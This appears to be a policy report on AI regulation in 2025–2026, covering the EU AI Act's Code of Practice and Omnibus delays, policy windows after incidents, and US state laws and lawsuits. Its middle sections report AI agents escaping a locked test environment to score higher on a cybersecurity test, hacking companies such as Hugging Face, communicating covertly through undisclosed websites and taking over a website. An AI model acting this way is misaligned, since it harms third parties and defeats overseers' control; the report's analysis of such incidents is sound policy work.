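Broad duties made the December deal easier to reach because governments could agree that developers should reduce serious risks without agreeing on how. CSIS says the duties were broad partly because the technology was new, which made detailed rules hard to write. Independent experts then drafted a Code of Practice with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

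The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms, such as violations of fundamental rights. Companies objected that the code's requirement for outside evaluations went beyond the Act, which allows developers to do their own. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the drafting group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework." The final code kept the requirement but narrowed it with exemptions.

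Most leading Western developers signed the code, including Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and rejected those on transparency and copyright. The Act still applied to both companies, but they had to show in some other way that they complied. Meta's refusal therefore could not block the Act's duties the way a governor's veto can block a state bill.

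Companies also tried to delay the duties. On 3 July 2025, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking the Commission to pause two sets of duties for two years: those on general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and those on high-risk uses, due a year later. The Commission publicly refused, and the general-purpose duties began on time. But they took effect gradually, because the Commission could not fine developers for another year and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply.

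If the benefit of these rules had halved every year after the December 2023 deal, about 32 percent would have been left when the duties began and 16 percent when fines became possible in August 2026. In the earlier example, a gradual approach is worthwhile only while more than 25 percent is left, so a one-year delay could decide whether it works. The halving rate is invented, and developers may have improved their practices before anyone could fine them.

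### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The Commission changed its position on the high-risk duties and, on 19 November 2025, proposed postponing them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* traces the proposal to complaints from industry and member states about the pace of implementation and the lack of technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show that they complied.

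Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out which duties changed.

| Duty | Original start | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | No delay; two new bans from December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | No delay |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI; disclosing deepfakes | August 2026 | No delay |
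| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The amendment kept the frontier duties but delayed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an unofficial guide to the Act, notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. This fits the theory that a reform becomes harder to reverse once it begins. By November 2025, most leading developers had signed the code and written the documents it required, so they had less to gain from a delay.

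But there are other explanations. Developers of general-purpose models had a code to follow, while companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for standards. The frontier duties also affected only a few companies, most of them American, whereas the high-risk duties affected banks, manufacturers and other businesses that employ voters in every member state. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to loosen its rules for technology companies, although that pressure doesn't explain why the duties American developers disliked stayed in place.

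The postponement was partly a concession to lobbying, but it also had practical grounds. According to Legal 500, the amendment's official reasons were the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Officials could check both claims, and a company cannot follow a standard that does not exist. Even so, companies got much of the delay they had requested in July 2025, which the Commission had refused.

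The staged dates made this delay harder to win. If each step needs a new law, opponents only have to stop the next bill. Here the high-risk duties were already law, so opponents needed the Commission to propose an amendment and the Parliament and the Council to approve it. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a deal expected in late April slipped because of disagreements over regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

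Legislators also had to choose between a fixed delay and one that depended on the standards. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Parliament and Council both rejected this and chose fixed dates. Under the Commission's version, the duties could have started sooner if the standards were ready early. But company staff help write European standards, and slow work in the standards committees could have postponed the duties until the proposal's final deadlines. Fixed dates remove this incentive to delay the standards, but the duties may then begin before the standards are ready.

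The delay could exempt some systems for much longer than 16 months. Under the Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities are treated separately. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside these rules for years. Van Wijnbergen's argument implies that companies will rush to launch systems before the duties begin, but nobody yet knows how many will.

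The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers general-purpose image tools if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. Legislators could move much faster on a specific harm that almost everyone recognised than on a long list of duties for hiring, credit and education.

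### Bad rules that stay and evidence that never arrives

A cautious early rule can be wrong and still be hard to replace. Pahle and colleagues cite the political scientist Paul Pierson's warning that a policy can become locked in even when an abandoned alternative would have worked better. He thought governments could sometimes switch to a different path but rarely did. This can happen in AI too. State legislatures kept copying the compute threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order even after models such as o1 had made it a poorer guide to what a model can do.

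An abrupt law can also lock in mistakes, and it usually contains more of them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly postponed the requirements without fixing this. Companies will face the same excessive duties in December 2027 if she is right, and the public has lost 16 months of protection if she is wrong. A delay is more valuable when legislators use it to find out whether she is right.

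Letting officials update a rule without a new law can limit lock-in, as the European AI Office can by designating smaller models. CSIS describes a weaker provision that California dropped from SB 53, which would have let the attorney general recommend covering smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval. This process would have been more democratic but much slower. Companies have reason to prefer it, because an official who can extend a rule alone could extend it to a developer that poses little danger.

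Waiting for evidence can also mean never acting, because the most convincing evidence of a catastrophic risk would be a catastrophe. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote a French environmental law under which a lack of certainty should not delay measures against large and irreversible damage, if their cost is acceptable. They say this precautionary principle lacks practical content. The principle doesn't settle the argument over AI licensing, because the two sides disagree about both the danger and the cost of licensing.

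Before reporting begins, a bill's sponsor could ask both sides which results would change their minds. The law could then name a test, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network without help, and a date for legislators to vote on the next step. If a developer can't name any result that would justify a licence, it probably wants delay more than evidence, and advocates should not present reporting as an experiment if they would demand a licence whatever the reports showed.

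A similar check will be possible in Europe, where companies asked for more time, saying they could not comply with the high-risk duties without standards. If the standards are ready well before December 2027 and the same companies ask for another postponement, the missing standards were probably not their main objection.

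## Use the period after a serious incident

An accident sometimes suddenly gives legislators the evidence they were waiting for. For a few months afterwards, voters pay attention, companies' assurances count for less, and a bill that has been stuck for years may pass. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into other companies' computers. By November, OpenAI and the head of Anthropic had both called for binding federal safety rules, but Congress had passed none by early December.

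### Why accidents weaken opposition

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent processes: officials notice problems, specialists work out proposals, and elections and public moods change what politicians want. A policy window opens when an event lets someone bring the three together, and it usually closes soon. Hardly anyone can write a good law in the weeks after an accident, so people with a draft ready have a large advantage.

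American drug law changed after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people in 1937. Its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent and had no legal duty to test the mixture. Congress had been arguing over a new drug law since 1933. It passed one in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, adding a requirement that manufacturers show a new drug was safe before selling it.

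In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called an accident that can change policy a focusing event. Such an event is sudden and rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and the public learns of it at almost the same time as officials. The timing matters because a company usually knows about a problem first and can prepare its explanation. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, everyone could see the result. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for more than a decade, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

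*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1993) explains why a policy can stay the same for decades and then change suddenly. A few officials and companies can control an issue as long as other people approve of it or ignore it. Once its reputation worsens, other committees, courts and state governments get involved, and the companies have many more people to persuade. This happened to American nuclear power in the 1970s, mostly before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. People can therefore credit an accident with a change that had already begun.

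### How long the advantage lasts

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem tends to fall once people learn what they would have to give up to solve it, and that another problem then takes its place. A company that expects this has a good reason to ask for further study.

The earlier bargaining example, in which a strict bill would cost a company $100 million and a compromise $15 million, gives an idea of how long a sponsor has. Suppose an accident raises the strict bill's chance of passing to 40 percent, and the chance then halves every three months (an invented rate). The expected cost of resisting is $40 million at first, $20 million after three months and $10 million after six, so the company has a reason to accept the compromise for only a little over four months. If it can delay a vote past that point, it does better by refusing.

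Laws written after an accident also tend to focus on that kind of accident. The Oil Pollution Act responded to the 1989 tanker spill by requiring tankers to have double hulls. The next major American spill, in 2010, came from a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The Act capped a rig operator's liability for damages, excluding clean-up costs, at $75 million, far less than the harm done.

### The break-ins of 2026

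OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Modal Labs and the AI model host Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused training because of it.

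The same month, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and on 9 September it disclosed a fourth case. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without authorization. They had also taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board. OpenAI officials had known about this takeover for weeks without making it public.

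These events match Birkland's description only in part, because the developers knew first and often chose when to tell everyone else. Slow disclosure probably kept the subject in the news longer than a single announcement would have, and it gave legislators a reason to doubt the developers' later assurances. But nobody was hurt, and a near miss is easier to dismiss than an incident that kills many people.

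### What the companies asked for, from July to September

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives also signed it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) names Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

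The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown or for any obligations on their own employers. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* turned the request into tentative proposals for American rules.

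thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the signatories' reason for involving the government: every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Economists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each gain 6 if both slow down and 3 if both race, while a developer that races alone gains 8 and leaves its rival with 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would reverse the choice. A company can therefore sincerely want a law requiring something that it refuses to do alone.

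Six days before the disclosure, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's position in a post titled *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He already supported federal testing, independent audits and incident reporting. But he warned states against adding much to the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

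In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned in December. The rules would apply to the few companies with the most capable systems and exempt start-ups. He also wanted companies to notify an organisation promptly if their models broke into its systems without permission. He wrote that governments should agree on when development must slow or stop. He did not say who could order a company to stop, or whether a federal law should override stricter state ones.

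*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI had already proposed mandatory evaluation of the most capable models in June. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* therefore overstates the change in OpenAI's federal demands when it calls the announcement a reversal. OpenAI's position on state laws changed more. Lehane endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, the two on outside checks of AI. NDTV reports that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four. The legislature had already passed all four, and Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of the endorsement, so OpenAI's support came too late to win the bills any votes, though it may help sponsors in other states.

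A few days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further, arguing that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly. One reason was that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors. The other was that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, which is an untested forecast.

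Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. The second needed other companies to take part, and some forms of it needed government support because of legal obstacles, so Anthropic had not promised to slow down by itself.

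### Support, suspicion and the investors

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposal, and that OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins."

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, but a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader most.

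Critics also question the evaluators' independence. According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from a company has a lot to lose by angering it. The conflict-of-interest rules in Illinois's audit law address this problem.

Investors had conflicting interests. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, and either a safety disaster or a law that delayed the next model could ruin a sale. Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, kept spending through the November elections, and its investors still had reasons to oppose regulation despite the two developers' promises.

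Meta refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice in 2025. But on 29 September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg signed an agreement at the White House and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

### The White House Accord

Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

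Under the Accord, each company should have four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems unintentionally
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

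The clause about unintended hacking directly addresses the July break-in. The audit resembles what Illinois will require, and the board committee gives directors a clear responsibility. But none of the four layers limits the speed of development or lets an official block a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings.

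Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. After the June directive against Anthropic, that anger was a real threat, but it depends on what he wants at the time and gives the public no rights.

The signatories allowed that their measures might later become law. Trump, though, seems to have treated the Accord as a substitute for a law. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* quotes him as seeing "tremendous self-policing", and the same day he said the United States should not "stifle" AI with restrictions.

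Anthropic still supported legislation after the Accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) noted that the Accord had encouraged steps like his own, but said it was time to go further. He proposed legislation with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed. Amodei also said that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Under both positions, Anthropic would give up some of what companies usually seek in exchange for supporting a law.

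### Can a promise prevent a law?

A voluntary commitment can prevent legislation by making a law seem less necessary. Suppose a safety law would bring the public a benefit of 100, and passing it would take 50 in effort and favours from its supporters. The benefit is greater than the effort, so they try to pass it. The companies then promise measures that bring 60 of the benefit. The law would now add only 40, which is less than the 50 needed to pass it, so its supporters give up.

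The public is no worse off if the companies keep their promise. In this example, a promise worth 60 that takes no political effort even beats a law worth 100 that takes 50 units of effort to pass. But if the companies later quietly cut back until the promise is worth only 20, a law would add 80, which would justify the original effort of 50. By then the accident is no longer in the news, and passing a law might take 90.

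Companies sometimes fall short of their voluntary promises. In the same post, thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access but not the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. That concern is legitimate, and a law would have to address it too, but a legislature would set the terms of an exception in public, while a company can change its own promise alone. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called voluntary commitments an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of human extinction from AI, and Amodei wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

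But companies' promises can make a law easier to pass. Leading developers promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and the next year California passed a law requiring it. A company that already pays an auditor loses less from a law requiring one, and may want competitors that made no promise to have to pay for one too.

The effect therefore depends heavily on whether legislators keep working on a bill after companies have promised voluntary steps. On 4 September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter urging all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. The letter said that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that the framework would not replace state, federal or international measures. A bill's sponsor can ask for voluntary steps on the same terms and still pursue the bill. She could also write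 the promised steps into the bill with a date, so that a company opposing it would have to explain why it objects to its own policy.

### What passed and what did not

The table shows the main American measures between the disclosure of 21 July and the beginning of December.

| Measure | Result | Connection to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside assessors and auditors | Signed on 9 September | Both began as bills in 2025 |
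| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September, without legal force | Includes a promise to prevent unintended hacking |
| Commerce Department's interim rule on renting restricted chips | Issued on 16 November | Concerns Chinese access to chips |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed; under revision | Introduced in June; new draft expands incident reporting |
| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Not passed | Would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents |
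| AI Kill Switch Act | Not passed | Would let an official order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not passed | Introduced in September |

The record partly fits Kingdon's account, because the only frontier AI statutes in the table that passed had been drafted the year before. Even those might have passed without the break-in. Illinois's audit law does not count because Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July, before the disclosure. In Europe, the disclosure did not stop a delay to the high-risk duties that was already under way, and the amendment took effect six days later.

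Some of the new federal proposals on Crowell & Moring's list closely fit the last incident. Making a developer pay when its agents hack someone is sensible, but it would do little about a model that helps a customer make a biological weapon. The rewritten FRONTIER Act is broader. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe a draft that would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. The bill's Republican co-author has not accepted the changes, so the broader version could lose his party's support.

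The leading developers had mostly dropped their open opposition to audits, testing and incident reporting before July. Anthropic had withheld Mythos in April, the government had forced two models off the market in June, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published federal proposals that same month. After July, OpenAI dropped its objections to particular state bills, and both companies began to talk about slowing down. The break-in seems to have sped up a change that had already started, much as the Three Mile Island accident did in nuclear power.

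The remaining disagreements are about scope, definitions and who decides. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead technical assessments and doesn't want frontier rules to apply to open models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's June proposal for leaving "severe risk" undefined, although the proposal's rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on that term. The institute cites cybersecurity law as a warning, because officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed an incident-reporting act in 2022. A company could support an AI law and later narrow it by influencing its definitions.

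Opposition changed much less outside the leading developers. Trump could still veto a bill, and Leading the Future still had money. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders in Congress were also lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Baumgartner and Jones would expect this, since sudden change usually takes an issue away from the people who control it.

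Less than five months after the incident, it is too early to conclude that no federal law will result. The drug law of 1938 took about eight months and the Oil Pollution Act took 17. On those timelines, a law would pass in March or December 2027. But both laws followed obvious harm, and Washington's attention had already begun to shift away from the incident. In November, a scandal over Nvidia and chip sales to China took up much of Washington's interest in AI, and the AI measures closest to passing before the end of the year were restrictions on chip exports.

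## Check that the law survives after it is signed

Public attention usually moves on once a law passes, but the companies it covers keep their lawyers and lobbyists. They can ask the legislature to delay the law's start date or add an exemption, press the agency to interpret a term narrowly, or persuade a budget committee to leave the enforcing office short of staff. They can also ask a court to block the law.

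Companies often gain by paying to delay a law. Suppose a duty costs a company $10 million a year and a lawsuit costs $2 million. If the suit has a 30 percent chance of pausing the duty for a year, it saves $3 million on average, so suing makes financial sense even if the company expects to lose. A small enforcement budget also helps companies that break the law. If officials have the staff to catch only one violation in twenty, a $1 million fine costs an offender $50,000 on average, and a company that saves $500,000 by skipping a report has little financial reason to file it.

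### Why some reforms last

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* asks why some admired reforms endure and others erode. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, explains that Patashnik chose reforms made on behalf of the general public, which had no powerful backers and often had powerful opponents. AI safety laws mostly fit that description.

Patashnik concludes that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement of interests and institutions and give new groups a reason to defend the change. Airline deregulation did both, and it lasted. Congress freed fares and routes in 1978 and later closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had kept new trunk airlines out for decades. New airlines entered and old ones rebuilt their networks around hubs, so a return to the old rules would have wrecked their investments. The tax reform of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates,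 but the committees that granted tax breaks kept their power and the lobbyists kept their clients. Within a few years Congress was raising rates and adding breaks again.

A law is also more vulnerable to repeal when its costs come before its benefits. Congress expanded Medicare in 1988 and repealed the expansion the next year, after older people protested that they had to pay premiums immediately for benefits they would receive later, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. AI safety laws have a similar weakness, because developers pay for staff and paperwork from the first day, while the main benefit is preventing accidents, which nobody can see.

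Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, distinguish policies that strengthen their own support from policies that undermine it, and apply the idea to the Affordable Care Act. The Senate voted down a repeal measure 51 to 49 in July 2017, but five months later Congress cut the law's penalty for going without insurance to zero. An AI law could likewise remain in force but lose the clause that made companies obey it.

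The state AI laws have so far created few groups that would lose much from repeal. Illinois's auditors may become one after 2028.

### California's first year

SB 53 took effect before the state had finished building its reporting system. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Office of Emergency Services had not released the official system by February 2026, though its website told developers where to send reports. Large developers must also give the office confidential summaries of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. Each should have filed at least three by December, but outsiders can't count them. The office must start publishing yearly anonymised figures on incidents in 2027.

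In February, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that its framework required the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute shows how much a law that enforces companies' own promises depends on how those promises are worded. Private parties have no right to enforce developers' safety duties under SB 53, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so the group could not sue under the law. Only the attorney general can seek its penalties.

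The July break-in tested the law more seriously. About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but a state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the break-in, so it did not qualify, and a company could let hundreds of agents escape in this way and still comply with the law.

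The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed would probably have required a report of the break-in, but Governor Hochul's rewrite adopted California's definition. A similar escape in January 2027 may therefore go unreported in New York too, unless the office there can widen the definition by rule.

### Suing under older laws

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He used the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that agents had escaped before the attack, and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during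 testing.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

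Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled. An injunction might matter more, because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, brought a broader case on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand. The unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs, but not Bonta, to show that they lost money or property.

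Bonta sued even though California depends on the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The attorney general may be less sensitive to that dependence because Californians elect him separately from the governor and he doesn't write the budget. When such an official enforces a law, it is harder for companies to weaken it through the governor alone.

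### New York gets ready

New York is building a larger office than it would need just to collect the documents its law requires. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, is part of the state's financial regulator. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Governor Hochul named its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September and promised more staff within months. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 and pay fees to support the office. Fees make an office less vulnerable to cuts in the general budget, though legislators can still limit what it spends.

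DIGIT must also publish a yearly report with its safety observations and any changes it recommends to the law, which gives officials a regular chance to ask for more power. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers. The state attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, National Law Review reports.

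Hochul has begun to talk about expanding the law she weakened. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that she is considering emergency shutdown mechanisms for advanced models. This is some evidence against the fear that passing a light law ends debate over stronger rules. But she has not yet had to decide whether to support an actual shutdown bill over the companies' objections.

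### Challenges in court

Elon Musk's xAI has brought or pursued at least three suits against state AI laws in 2026. None challenges a frontier safety law, but the rulings could affect how states write one.

| State law | Main claims against it | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data | Taking of trade secrets without compensation, compelled speech, vagueness | Federal district judge refused to block it on 5 March; Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November |
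| Colorado's SB 24-205, on discrimination by AI systems | xAI: free speech and interstate commerce. Justice Department: equal protection | Federal magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement on 27 April; the state has since repealed the law |
| Minnesota's HF 1606, which bans AI tools that create fake nude images | Free speech | Federal district judge refused an injunction on 4 September; xAI appealed |

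In the California case, Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which made it harder for xAI to argue that nobody could comply without revealing trade secrets. Bernal decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, so the law's constitutionality is still undecided.

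The appeal matters more for SB 53, which also requires companies to publish information. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A ruling for California would make a similar challenge to SB 53 less likely to succeed, but it would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

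In Minnesota, xAI lost largely because it filed late. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the company filed its motion nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect. The judge said little about the free speech claim, so Minnesota's victory gives other states almost no guidance on whether such a ban is constitutional.

Colorado's law had the worst outcome for its sponsors. Legislators passed it in 2024 and had postponed it once, to June 2026, before xAI sued in April. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* sets out the arguments. xAI said that the law would force it to change what its chatbot Grok expresses, and that a state cannot regulate every system that affects even one of its residents. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it upheld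 California's rules on pork from other states. The Justice Department added that Colorado discriminated by exempting AI used to increase diversity.

Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that both sides had asked for the pause and that legislators were already drafting replacements. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the state had repealed the law by July. Colorado never enforced it. The suit was only one cause. The law also covered employers, lenders and hospitals that used AI, so it had many more opponents than a frontier law, and few people had invested in making it work during the two years of waiting.

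Federal involvement makes a state law harder to defend. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department also supported the company in that dispute. A drafter can prepare by recording the evidence behind each duty, avoiding rules about what a model may output, and adding a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

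### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had much stronger enforcement powers than any American state. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the limit is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

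The Commission prepared for this in 2025 by publishing guidelines on who counts as a developer and a template for summaries of training content. It also accepted the Code of Practice as an adequate way to comply. It promised that for the first year it would treat companies that had signed the code but not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. Companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information.

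Fines will take time because the Commission has to send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Four months without a fine would therefore be weak evidence about whether the Act works. The Commission's requests for documents, and the changes developers make in response, are better early evidence, although the public may not see either.

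### A promise that one company could change

In 2023 Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy instead relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

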